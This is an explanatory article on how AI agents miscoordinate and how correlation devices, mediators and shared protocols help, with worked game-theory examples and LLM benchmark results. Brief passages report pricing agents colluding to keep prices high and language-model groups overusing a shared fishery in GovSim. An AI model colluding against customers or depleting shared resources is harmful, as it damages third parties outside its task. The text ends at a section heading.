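# Mediators, correlation devices and shared protocols as remedies for miscoordination among AI agents

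## Why do well-meaning AI agents miscoordinate?

Coordination among AI agents means getting several AI systems, each choosing its own actions, to act in ways that fit together. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal for someone without asking about every step. It might make bookings, buy things, edit files or run code. Most agents now run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and they increasingly work alongside other agents, some serving the same user and others serving different users. Even if each agent serves its own user faithfully, the joint result can be bad because nothing determines which agent does what.

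In a February 2026 engineering post, Anthropic described a simple case of miscoordination. Several Claude agents were working in parallel to get open-source programs to compile. As long as there were many separate failing tests, each agent worked on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task. Although the agents had the same goal and any one of them would have made progress alone, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

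### Matching, splitting and the social dilemma

Game theory models such cases as games. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for the player or, if the player is an agent faithfully serving a user, for that user. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A player with a pure strategy takes one fixed action, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses an action at random, with probabilities it has set. If mixed strategies are allowed, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. Many games have several, and then the theory alone does not predict which one will occur.

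Miscoordination is a bad joint outcome that arises because the agents' choices do not fit together, even though a better outcome was available to all of them. It comes in two forms. In a matching problem, the agents need to choose the same thing, such as a file format, a meeting point or a side of the road. In a splitting problem, they need to choose different things, such as different bugs to fix, machines to use or hours to run. Two people who can talk by telephone find both problems about equally easy, but copies of one program that cannot communicate find splitting much harder than matching because they tend to make the same choice.

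In a social dilemma, by contrast, each agent gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. Overfishing is the standard example. The agents already know which action benefits them most, so advice about who should do what will not change their behavior unless their incentives also change. Language models have this problem too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of models manage a shared fishery, pasture or river, the best of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

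Hammond, Chan and their co-authors wrote that survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation. It contains the best-known classification of such failures, which sorts them by what the agents want. In the survey's usage, miscoordination is failure among agents with the same or nearly the same objective. Conflict is failure among agents whose objectives differ but overlap, and it includes any outcome where someone could have done better without anyone doing worse, such as a lawsuit, a war or an overfished lake. Collusion is cooperation that the rest of us do not want, as when pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level at customers' expense.

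By that standard, a collision between the agents of two rival firms is a conflict, since the firms want different things. Hammond and colleagues do extend "miscoordination" to settings with a large element of common interest, such as two self-driving cars on one road, where a crash would harm both far more than either could gain by pushing ahead. The definition given above is broader still and requires only that a better outcome was open to everyone. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have identical aims, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, and none has a motive to lie or deviate. They expect such failures to become rarer as models get better at communicating. This optimism does not carry over to the broader definition, because the agents of two rival firms may each want to be the one that makes the announcement.

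### Two firms and one computing pool

Suppose two firms share a computing pool, and each has an AI agent that submits its jobs. In each period an agent can Claim the capacity it would like or Yield and run a smaller job. If both Claim, the pool jams and neither firm gets anything done. The payoffs are these, with agent A's first in each cell:

| | B Claims | B Yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A Claims** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
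| **A Yields** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The game has two pure equilibria. In each, one agent claims and its firm gets 7, while the other yields and its firm gets 2. If A claims and B yields, A would drop from 7 to 6 by switching and B would drop from 2 to 0, so neither switches. The same holds with the roles swapped. Claim–Claim is not an equilibrium because either agent would gain by yielding (2 instead of 0). Yield–Yield has the highest total payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because either agent would gain by claiming (7 instead of 6).

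There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let p be the probability that the other agent Claims. Claiming then earns 7(1 − p) on average, and yielding earns 2p + 6(1 − p), which is 6 − 4p. An agent is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, so 7 − 7p = 6 − 4p and each agent Claims with probability p = 1/3. Each earns 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and one time in nine both Claim and the pool jams. Both firms would be better off if both agents yielded and earned 6 each, but neither agent can bring this about by changing only its own behaviour.

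A faithful agent chooses the action that is best for its user, so it should Claim if the other agent will Yield with a probability above 2/3, and otherwise Yield. The other agent reasons the same way, so each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and neither user's instructions settle what to expect. Firm A prefers the equilibrium in which A Claims, and firm B prefers the other. If each agent plays its part in the equilibrium its own user prefers, both Claim and both firms get zero. More loyalty does not help, and neither does more skill at reading the other side, since two agents that each judge the other to be cautious will both Claim. Hammond and colleagues list this among the causes of conflict: there are several reasonable ways to divide a resource, and the parties make incompatible demands.

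Two agents could still reach the 6, 6 outcome if they are copies of one model. Each can reason that the other will make the same choice, which leaves only Claim–Claim and Yield–Yield, so it should Yield. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. It may well be right for copies that know they are copies, but it has little basis when two firms chose their models separately and wrote their own instructions. An agent confident that its partner will yield can still earn its user one more unit by claiming.

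The shared-pool game is close to a social dilemma, but it is not one because no action is best regardless of what the other agent does. If the payoff for a jam were 3, 3 instead of 0, 0, Claim would be better in every case (7 against 6, and 3 against 2). Both agents would Claim, and each firm would get 3 when it could have had 6. A recommendation to Yield would be useless in that altered game because the agents would already know that Claim is better, whereas in the original game they do not know what to do.

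### A ceiling on splitting by chance

Identical agents that need to act differently might try choosing at random. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest success rate this can achieve. Suppose each of N agents independently draws one of K tasks from the same probability distribution. With two agents, the chance that both draw a given task is the square of that task's probability, so the total chance of a collision is the sum of these squares. The sum is smallest when all tasks are equally likely, and it then equals 1/K. The chance that the two agents take different tasks is therefore at most 1 − 1/K, which is one half when there are two tasks.

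With more agents an even spread is still the best they can do, and one can count the agents off one by one. The second avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on, which gives

best chance that all N differ = (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Three agents facing three tasks all choose different tasks at most 2 times in 9. For five agents and five tasks, the maximum is under 4%. The chance of success falls further when agents have to choose repeatedly. Two agents that want to clear eight tasks in the minimum of four rounds have to choose different tasks with eight, six, four and two tasks left, and their best chance of doing so is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. This ceiling depends only on the numbers of agents and tasks, so a better model, a better shared prompt or a different amount of randomness does not change it. There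 is no such ceiling when agents need to choose the same task, because they will match every time if they all put their whole weight on one task.

The result rests on two assumptions, and the remedies address different ones. The first is that the agents draw from the same distribution. If the agents have something that distinguishes them, such as a number, they can favour different tasks. Yuan and colleagues show that two agents are certain to split only if their distributions have no task in common, and certain to match only if their distributions are identical, so making the distributions differ to help agents split will hurt them when they next have to match. The second assumption is that the draws are independent. If both agents can see the same coin flip, they can use it to split every time.

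In the shared-pool game, two identical, independent agents reach one of the pure equilibria at most half the time. At the mixed equilibrium, they do so four times in nine.

### What language models manage on their own

The analysis so far assumes ideal players, and language models might do better or worse. They are trained on a great deal of human writing and could share habits that payoff tables leave out. Several recent experiments tested them in games without communication or a correlation device.

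The broadest study, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), ran about 53,000 single-round games with 13 models. Eleven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their makers' servers. Each agent saw the payoffs, was told that the others were running the same model, and had to maximise its own reward. The experimenters rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

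They scored each result by the joint payoff, on a scale from −1 for the worst outcome to +1 for the best, with zero at the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In the shared-pool game, the mixed equilibrium's total of 9.33 would score zero. Both agents yielding would score +1, a jam would score −1, and the two pure equilibria, which each total 9, would score just under zero. A high score in a game of this type means that both agents held back, though each could have gained by not doing so.

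### Matching goes well, within a family

Copies of the same model did well in games that call for both players to choose the same action. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of two-player game. Most of the open-weight models scored above zero in the plain matching games. Two of them, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in public-goods games and in the stag hunt, where joint effort has the highest payoff but acting alone is safer. Neither model size nor the number of available actions predicted success.

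Payoffs cannot explain how players succeed at pure matching, because every matching outcome has the same payoff. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that humans succeed by using focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone for reasons other than their payoffs. For example, two people trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 without conferring will often match on 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models also have focal points, and whether they share them with humans. They gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions that around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. The main analysis uses seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

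Aharon and colleagues measure coordination as the chance that two randomly chosen answers agree, multiplied by the number of options, so that random picking would score about 1. When the task was to match a partner, people scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Matched within their own family, the large Llama models together scored 2.24 and 2.50, and the large Qwen models 1.92 and 2.14. When the researchers pooled all seven models, people in Nottingham clearly outscored them. Which answer a model picks as the focal point seems to depend partly on who trained it, so agents from different makers may not converge on one by themselves.

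When asked to choose among five times of the week, most people who had to match answers chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On other questions the models often chose the first option in the list, which could not help them match because the experimenters had shuffled the lists. Asking for more reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B wrote longer justifications and still chose the first option. Telling the models to answer as someone from Nottingham brought them up to the human level or past it. The human answers come from small groups in two cities, so these results do not measure how well models match people in general.

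Conventions can also clash. In an experiment for the survey by Hammond and colleagues, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, which they took as the Indian convention. Either convention works when all drivers follow it, but the trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The failure rate itself means little, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and the experimenters created the clash on purpose.

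### Splitting is where copies fail

In the games of Sinishaw and colleagues where the two players had to choose different actions, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, but the same models had positive scores in matching and public-goods games. In Chicken, the class of games that includes the shared-pool game, most open-weight models scored near zero, with a range from −0.21 to 0.76.

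The two hosted models did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in Chicken and in the pure splitting games. Two copies drawing from the same distribution should hardly be able to beat the symmetric equilibrium in a splitting game, so they must have used some difference between them. Most likely they used their player labels, since one copy played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, but Sinishaw and colleagues did not test for this and describe the two agents' information as symmetric. Whether the labels explain the scores matters because agents sharing a computing pool are not automatically labelled as first and second player.

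The models did worse in Sinishaw and colleagues' games between teams of two or three agents. With three actions to choose from, most models scored below the equilibrium benchmark in nearly every type of game. The researchers left the two hosted models out of the team games to save money, so we don't know whether the strongest models would also have done worse. Every game in the study was between copies of the same model, so we can learn little from them about two firms whose agents come from different suppliers.

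Repeated play gives agents a chance to recover from a collision. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring and asked each to pick one of two colours, different from its neighbours'. The agents could see past choices and keep private notes, but could not talk. If all start with the same colour, the obvious move is to switch, but then they all switch together and still match, round after round. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 escaped this loop, typically by noting that it should wait a turn before changing. Averaged over the run, it got 57 to 73% of the way from the starting position to the best possible colouring. GPT-4.1 Nano stayed under 5%, and three other OpenAI models also kept looping. A simple program that changes colour with probability 0.3 scored higher than o3, at 75 to 83%. o3's only advantage over the program was somewhat steadier behaviour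 once the colouring was good.

In a few extra trials, GPT-5.1 came up with a standard technique from distributed computing, in which the agent with the smallest identification number switches while the others stay. This rule works only if the other agents adopt it too, and even copies of the same model don't automatically do so. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) told agents that their partner was identical, but according to Yuan and colleagues, the agents still didn't settle on a convention.

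### A label is useless without a rule, and a rule without a label

Yuan and colleagues tested whether agents that have a distinguishing mark know how to use it. In their test, DivvyBench, two agents have ten rounds to clear eight targets, choosing simultaneously and without exchanging messages. The team clears a Competitive target only if exactly one agent picks it, and a Cooperative target only if both pick it in the same round. Mixed episodes contain both kinds. The agents were copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and their prompts differed only in a line that made one the Leader and the other the Follower.

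With the model's randomness turned off, the agents completed no Competitive episodes, either without labels or with labels alone. The label "leader" did not specify which targets belonged to the leader, so both agents went for the same obvious target, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Yuan and colleagues call this the symmetry trap. Turning up the randomness separated the agents on some steps, but it also did so when they had to meet.

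Another popular method, called Theory of Mind, asks each agent to predict what the other will do and respond to that. Here, the predictions mostly repeated the agent's own reasoning. They were right more than 90% of the time in Cooperative episodes, where the agents hardly needed them, but only about 30% of the time in Competitive ones.

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Theory of Scene, is a block of instructions that goes to every agent. It has the agent first decide whether the work overlaps or has already been divided, then classify each target as one that needs everyone, one that only a single agent can take, or one that has to be done in stages. Targets for a single agent are put in an order that both can work out from the scene, and each agent takes the share that its role picks out. The success rates, with some randomness left on and the same labels for every method, were:

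| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Theory of Mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

In one variation, the agents kept their instructions but lost their labels. With the randomness off, Competitive success fell to 0.7%. Calling the agents A0 and A1 brought it back to 92.7%, and calling them Leader and Follower brought it to 100%. One bit of difference between the agents was enough for them to coordinate, provided they also had a rule for using it.

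In one respect, the method could help two firms with a computing pool more than one might expect. It worked almost as well when the second agent ran on a different model (98 to 100% on average), or when only one of the two agents had the instructions and the other reasoned in its usual way (97 to 98%). However, when only one agent had the instructions, 36% of the rounds in Competitive episodes were wasted, and agents in a single-round game get no second try.

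The larger obstacle is that DivvyBench agents share one goal and don't care which targets they get, so both can accept whatever the labels imply. In the shared-pool game, the label that determines who goes first also determines who gets 7 and who gets 2, so each firm has a reason to want the better label for its own agent. Yuan and colleagues also ran GovSim, where each of five agents looks after its own harvest, and the pool lasted for 85% of the rounds on average, against 32% under Theory of Mind. But equal shares are available in GovSim, and all five agents had received the same instructions. Even so, the pool sometimes collapsed in a single round because the agents divided up the whole stock, when they normally divided only the part that would grow back.

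Sometimes the setting gives agents a rule for choosing among equilibria. Aharon and colleagues also tested the Bargaining Table, in which two players on a board separately assign each of several discs to one player or the other, and both incur a penalty for every disc they disagree about. Any complete division is an equilibrium, and each player would like more discs. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, left few discs in dispute and behaved much like a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. Distance breaks the tie here, as a label does in DivvyBench. When two firms have equal claims on one pool, neither is nearer, so they need another way to break the tie.

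Four remedies could help well-meaning agents coordinate. A correlation device sends each agent a public or private signal recommending an action, which the agent is free to disobey. A mediator chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it and has no control over the rest. Conditional commitments require no third party, because each agent makes a binding promise whose content depends on the others' commitments. Shared communication standards, such as the open Agent2Agent (A2A) standard, let agents from different makers find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks, so they can at least try to agree on who does what.

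## How does a device that only recommends actions help?

Traffic lights are a familiar correlation device. A driver who sees a red light expects the cross traffic to keep moving, so stopping makes sense even though the light cannot stop the car. The game theorist Robert Aumann developed the general theory in papers of 1974 and 1987. Its main concept is the correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions such that every agent does best to follow its recommendation if the others follow theirs. Game theorists often call the device a mediator, although it differs from a third party that acts on the agents' behalf.

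### A coin that both agents can see

Two firms that share a computing pool could let a fair coin decide who goes first. On heads, A Claims and B Yields, and on tails they swap. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so neither agent gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it. The pool never jams, and each firm averages 4.5, getting 7 half the time and 2 the other half.

The coin is fair to both firms, but it gives each 4.5, slightly less than the 4.67 each would get at the mixed equilibrium, where the agents randomise separately. The coin prevents the jam, which happens one time in nine at the mixed equilibrium, but it also prevents both agents from yielding, which gives the highest total and happens four times in nine. A more elaborate public signal would not help much. Once both agents have seen the same signal, they must play a Nash equilibrium, or one of them would gain by deviating.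 A public signal can therefore only determine which Nash equilibrium they play, and none of the three in this game gives the firms more than 9.33 in total.

If agents only have to split tasks and don't care who gets which, a public signal is enough. Every split without a collision is then an equilibrium, and none is better than another. A public draw that assigns five tasks to five agents works every time, whereas five identical agents choosing at random succeed less than 4% of the time. The draw must identify the agents by something they can recognise, such as a number. A device that messages each agent separately avoids this requirement because it can send each one a different task.

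### Private recommendations

Aumann showed that private signals can achieve more than any public one. Suppose a device draws one of three cards with equal probability. On the first card both agents Yield, on the second A Claims and B Yields, and on the third B Claims and A Yields. The device then sends each agent only its own recommended action.

An agent that receives Claim knows that the other has received Yield, so it obeys and gets 7, where yielding would get it 6. An agent that receives Yield cannot tell which of two cards the device drew. The other agent is equally likely to claim or to yield, so obeying earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average and claiming earns (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5, which means this agent obeys too. Each firm then gets 7, 2 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 5.

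This works only if the signals are private. An agent told to yield does so because the other may have been told to claim. If both agents could see the card on which both yield, each would know that the other was about to yield and would claim instead. A leak to just one agent also breaks the arrangement. If A can see B's signal, A will claim whenever B is told to yield, which raises A's average payoff from 5 to 5.33 and lowers B's to 3.67 if B still obeys.

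### Obedience as a set of inequalities

Write q(CY) for the probability that the device recommends Claim to A and Yield to B, and likewise for the other three pairs. When A receives Claim, it prefers to obey if

7·q(CY) + 0·q(CC) ≥ 6·q(CY) + 2·q(CC), which simplifies to q(CY) ≥ 2·q(CC).

When A receives Yield, it prefers to obey if

2·q(YC) + 6·q(YY) ≥ 0·q(YC) + 7·q(YY), which simplifies to 2·q(YC) ≥ q(YY).

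The same reasoning for B gives q(YC) ≥ 2·q(CC) and 2·q(CY) ≥ q(YY). A device whose probabilities satisfy all four obedience inequalities is a correlated equilibrium. In a larger game, there is one inequality for each agent, each action the device might recommend and each alternative to it:

Σ q(recommended action, others' actions) × [payoff from the alternative − payoff from the recommended action] ≤ 0,

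where the sum runs over everything the others might be doing. Every Nash equilibrium passes this test. It is the special case in which the agents' actions are statistically independent.

The inequalities are linear in the probabilities, so choosing the best device is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder in general because it involves products of the agents' separate probabilities.

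To maximise the firms' total payoff, the designer never recommends a jam and recommends that both yield as often as the inequalities allow. Each one-sided outcome must be at least half as likely as both yielding, so the best device puts probability 1/2 on both yielding and 1/4 on each one-sided outcome. Each firm then averages 6/2 + 7/4 + 2/4 = 5.25, and their total of 10.5 is the highest in any correlated equilibrium of this game.

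The gain weakens the incentive to obey. An agent that receives Yield from this device knows that the other will claim with probability 1/3, so it expects 14/3 whether it obeys or not. The table shows the trade-off between the average payoff and the incentive to obey.

| Chance that both Yield | Each one-sided outcome | Average payoff | Loss from disobeying Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 5.25 | 0 |
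| 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.10 | 0.29 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.80 | 1.00 |
| 0 (the public coin) | 1/2 | 4.50 | 2.00 |

The inequalities also confirm that a device that only recommends actions cannot resolve a social dilemma. In the altered game, where each firm's payoff from a jam is 3, A would obey Yield only if 2·q(YC) + 6·q(YY) ≥ 3·q(YC) + 7·q(YY), which is impossible unless both probabilities are zero. Resolving the dilemma requires a stronger remedy, such as a mediator that acts for the agents.

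### What an agent has to believe before it obeys

To compare obeying with disobeying, an agent has to know the odds the device uses. Aumann's 1987 paper showed that rational players who start from the same beliefs about the signals will play a correlated equilibrium. Faruk Gul later objected that the assumption of shared starting beliefs is hard to justify. One solution is to announce the odds publicly before the draw. Two firms would also want to check that the device uses the odds it announces.

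The designer has to know the payoffs. If firm A has an urgent job and a jam would harm it less than a delay would, A's agent may claim when it should yield.

Each agent also has to expect the other to obey. Suppose A has received Claim. As in the game without a device, A should claim only if B yields with a probability of at least 2/3, so A has to think B at least that likely to obey. If A thinks B is less likely to obey, A should yield, and the device has then failed to get the pool fully used. Each agent's doubts can also increase the other's. Ignoring the device is also an equilibrium, because if B ignores its messages, A gains nothing by following its own. The experimental paper *Coordination via correlation* points out that adding a device creates more equilibria and so, in one respect, makes the coordination problem worse.

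One response is to design recommendations that agents will follow even if they doubt that all the others will. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) studies projects in which each agent gains more from cooperating when others cooperate too. It puts the invited agents in an order and requires each one to gain from cooperating even if only the agents before it do so. This condition, called sequential obedience, is stricter than Aumann's, which lets each agent count on the others to follow their recommendations. In an example with three agents, a plan that invites all of them to cooperate meets Aumann's condition but not sequential obedience.

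Finally, the device depends on its messages arriving. Under the 5.25 device, an agent whose message goes missing knows only that the other agent will claim one time in four. Its best choice is to claim, which earns 5.25 on average against 5 for yielding, but a quarter of the time the other agent claims too and the pool jams. Under the public coin's odds, an agent without a message would do better to yield.

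### How often people follow recommendations

Experiments with people show which of these conditions matter most. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had 192 people, most of them students at the University of Pittsburgh, play a close relative of the shared-pool game. A jam paid nothing, a one-sided outcome paid one player 9 and the other 3, and mutual restraint paid each player 7. Everyone played 40 rounds against changing opponents, 20 of them with private recommendations. The instructions included the odds and contained no encouragement to obey, and a quiz question checked that people knew they were free to disobey.

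The experimenters tried four devices. One recommended each of the three outcomes without a jam with equal probability, and another flipped a coin to choose which player would claim. A "bad" device also satisfied the obedience inequalities, but it recommended a jam one time in five, and following it paid less than playing without advice. A "very good" device recommended mutual restraint 80% of the time. Following it would have given the highest payoff, but it violated the inequalities because a player told to show restraint would do better by claiming. People who ignored the advice and played the mixed equilibrium would still match the recommendation about half the time, so the table includes that benchmark.

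| Device | Payoff if all obey | Share obeyed | Share expected by chance | Payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Coin | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

People followed advice well above chance only when it came from a correlated equilibrium that paid more than they could expect without advice. They learned to disregard the very good device's advice, following it only 51% of the time over the last five rounds. They seem not to have followed advice simply to please the experimenters.

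The failure of the bad device is harder to explain with the theory, because obeying was each player's best choice if the other obeyed. Duffy and Feltovich found that so many people ignored the advice that players had almost no incentive to follow it. People were also somewhat more likely to obey if obeying had worked out well for them before.

Even the successful devices produced little of the expected benefit. Players without recommendations earned 5.39 on average, and the differences in earnings between the devices were not statistically significant. With equal weights, both players in a pair obeyed only 53% of the time, and they still jammed in 14% of rounds, compared with 16% without advice. However, players who obeyed more often earned more. By the reasoning used above for the shared pool, a player in this game should follow a recommendation to claim if the partner obeys requests for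 restraint at least 60% of the time, and partners obeyed them 73% of the time.

An earlier experiment suggests why people hesitate. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2006) used a similar game and a device that paid 31.1 points on average, compared with 20.4 at the mixed equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich report that people followed roughly 80% of its recommendations. As with the 5.25 device, a player who was told to hold back and was sure that the partner would obey expected the same payoff from either action.

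When Cason and Sharma replaced the human partner with a robot that always followed its recommendations, people did play the equilibrium, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Concern about the other person's payoff therefore does not explain the difference. People had lacked confidence in what a human partner would do. Designers of AI agents may be able to provide that confidence more easily than people can, by letting each side verify that the other's agent follows its recommendations.

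Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium without a device, by adjusting to each other over many rounds. In a laboratory game resembling matching pennies, Friedman, Rabanal and Rud (2022) found that average play over time came close to a correlated equilibrium more efficient than the game's only Nash equilibrium. But this requires repeated play, and the players cannot choose which correlated equilibrium they reach.

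### Designing for costs the device does not know

Engineers who use such devices usually have to guess the agents' payoffs. *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) treats an agent's gain from disobeying as an estimate plus a random error, and requires each obedience inequality to hold with a chosen probability, called the confidence level. In effect, this adds a safety margin to each inequality that grows with the uncertainty and the confidence level. The inequalities remain linear, so linear programming can still find the best device.

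The margin matters because the designer may misestimate what an agent gains by claiming. Suppose that in the shared pool the error in this estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the 5.25 device, an agent that receives Yield will disobey half the time, because the estimated gain is zero and the error is as likely to be positive as negative. A smaller error would not change that. The agent obeys 84% of the time with equal weights and about 98% of the time under the device that averages 4.8.

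In numerical experiments, the margins reduced the realised cost of coordination by up to 35%. The largest reductions came at intermediate confidence levels, because a very high level rules out too many good joint outcomes. The analysis also shows that an agent's costs are most worth investigating when the designer is very uncertain about them, the agent's recommendations come up often, and its inequalities most limit the joint result.

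The same group applied the idea to airports. A virtual queue keeps departing aircraft at the gate instead of letting them wait on the taxiway with their engines running. A controller decides how many aircraft each airline may push back from the gate, but the airline chooses which ones and keeps its delay costs private. In *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026), the controller also recommends particular aircraft to each airline. In simulations with up to 210 aircraft an hour eligible for pushback, these recommendations reduced accumulated delay by up to about 8.9% compared with first come, first served.

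Scale is a serious obstacle because the linear program needs one probability for every joint action. Fourteen aircraft that can each stay or go have 16,384 joint actions. In *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026), the controller has four minutes for each decision, and the full program takes longer than that once there are nine aircraft. The paper's faster method finds pure Nash equilibria that hold at the required confidence level and randomises only among those. It stayed within the limit for all 14 aircraft. The simulated airlines also deviated less often than under the full program, although delay costs were somewhat higher.

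The shortcut loses the benefit of private signals, because a lottery over pure Nash equilibria would work just as well if everyone could see the draw. In the shared-pool game, it could offer only the coin flip, at 4.5 each, and not the 5 or 5.25 that depend on sometimes asking both agents to yield. That may be a sensible trade for an airport, but it makes the version fast enough for heavy traffic closer to a public traffic light than to Aumann's private cards. The airlines in these studies are also simulated and deviate only when the cost model makes it worthwhile, so the delay figures assume better compliance than the experiments with people would suggest.

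### Learning the payoffs by asking or watching

A coordinator could instead start with no cost model and learn as it goes. In *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium*, Fang, Deshwal and Yu (2025) describe a coordinator that proposes a distribution over joint actions and asks each player for its regret, meaning how much the player could lower its cost by not following the recommendations. The coordinator uses a statistical model of the answers so far to choose the next distribution, and stops when the average regret is close to zero. The researchers demonstrated the method on drivers sharing a road network, with the coordinator acting as a routing app.

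The coordinator never sees the players' cost functions, but it takes their reports of regret as true, so a player might exaggerate its regret to get better recommendations. The measure of regret is also weaker than the obedience inequalities, because it compares following every recommendation with always taking one fixed alternative. A player could have zero regret by this measure and still gain by disobeying one of the recommendations. The two tests are equivalent in a game with two actions, such as the shared pool, but can differ with three or more.

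Fang and colleagues present a theorem that the tests agree in convex games, where a blend of two choices is never worse than the average of the two. The theorem cannot hold in general, because a finite game whose players may randomise is convex in this sense, and the tests can disagree in such games. The weaker test is enough if agents must promise to obey before they see their recommendations. If they decide afterwards, the full set of inequalities must hold.

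*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) avoids self-reports. Its coordinator sends private recommendations and infers from the agents' actions which devices they will obey. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) uses recommendations to steer many simulated drivers towards the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time. That pattern is often not an equilibrium, since some drivers would save time by switching routes. The steering acts on the drivers' trial-and-error learning, so agents that could work out their best route directly might not stay on the recommended routes.

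### Do language models obey?

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, by Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), proposes a formula for predicting how people and AI models play. It does not test obedience, although its title comes closest to this section's question. The formula allows each obedience inequality to fail by a certain amount, called the slack, and picks the most evenly spread distribution that satisfies the loosened inequalities. The researchers tested it on 201,600 one-shot choices by six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in twelve two-player games that people had played in an earlier experiment.

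The researchers compared the new formula with a standard model in which players choose better actions more often but make their mistakes independently. On their measure of error, where zero is a perfect fit, the new formula averaged 0.004 for human pairs and the standard model averaged 0.009. For AI pairs, the figures were 0.235 and 0.243, an improvement of only 3%. The standard model fit better for human–AI pairs, which the researchers constructed by combining separate human and AI choices. The new formula had a clearer advantage in games with more actions or three players.

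We can learn little about correlation devices from these results. The study does not report giving the models any recommendations, so "obedience" is only a way of describing their choices. In a two-by-two game, the formula uses four adjustable slacks to describe a distribution with three free numbers, while the standard model has only one adjustable number. The comparison also uses the same data for fitting and testing. The more informative finding may be that both formulas describe AI play less well than human play.

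No published study appears to have given language-model agents private recommendations with known odds and counted how often they obeyed. In the nearest work, the models receive other kinds of signal. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a coordinator that adjusts the prompts of several models so that they settle on one way to work together. This raised scores on six reasoning and planning benchmarks by an average of 4.3 percentage points over other prompt-based methods, without retraining the models. However, the models shared a task, and the prompt adjustments were not advice that a model could weigh against its own user's interests.

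In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the signal is a score for how similar the other player is. In a game of Chicken like the shared pool, most models yielded about 90% of the time without a score, which matches that game's mixed equilibrium. Any similarity score made them yield more often, usually every time. Self-interested players choosing independently would not do that, since each could gain by claiming.

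Copies of a strong model may therefore gain little from a device in such games. On the scale used by Sinishaw and colleagues, the 5.25 device would score about 0.44 in the shared-pool game, whereas copies of GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 or more in Chicken without a device. A device would most help two firms whose agents come from different makers, because they cannot count on such restraint.

Duffy and Feltovich's four devices would be a good test for such agents, especially the one that people learned to ignore. A model trained to follow instructions might keep obeying it. Two obedient agents would both do well, but an obedient agent would keep yielding to one that claims whenever doing so benefits it, leaving the obedient agent's user worse off.

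## What can a mediator do that a recommendation cannot?

A mediator acts in place of any agent that delegates to it, as a broker does for a client. With a correlation device, each agent still chooses its own action after it receives a recommendation.

Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the main theory in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Their mediator is reliable, meaning it always does what it has announced. This reliability is its only source of power, because it can neither force agents to use it nor change the rules of the game.

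### A plan for every set of delegators

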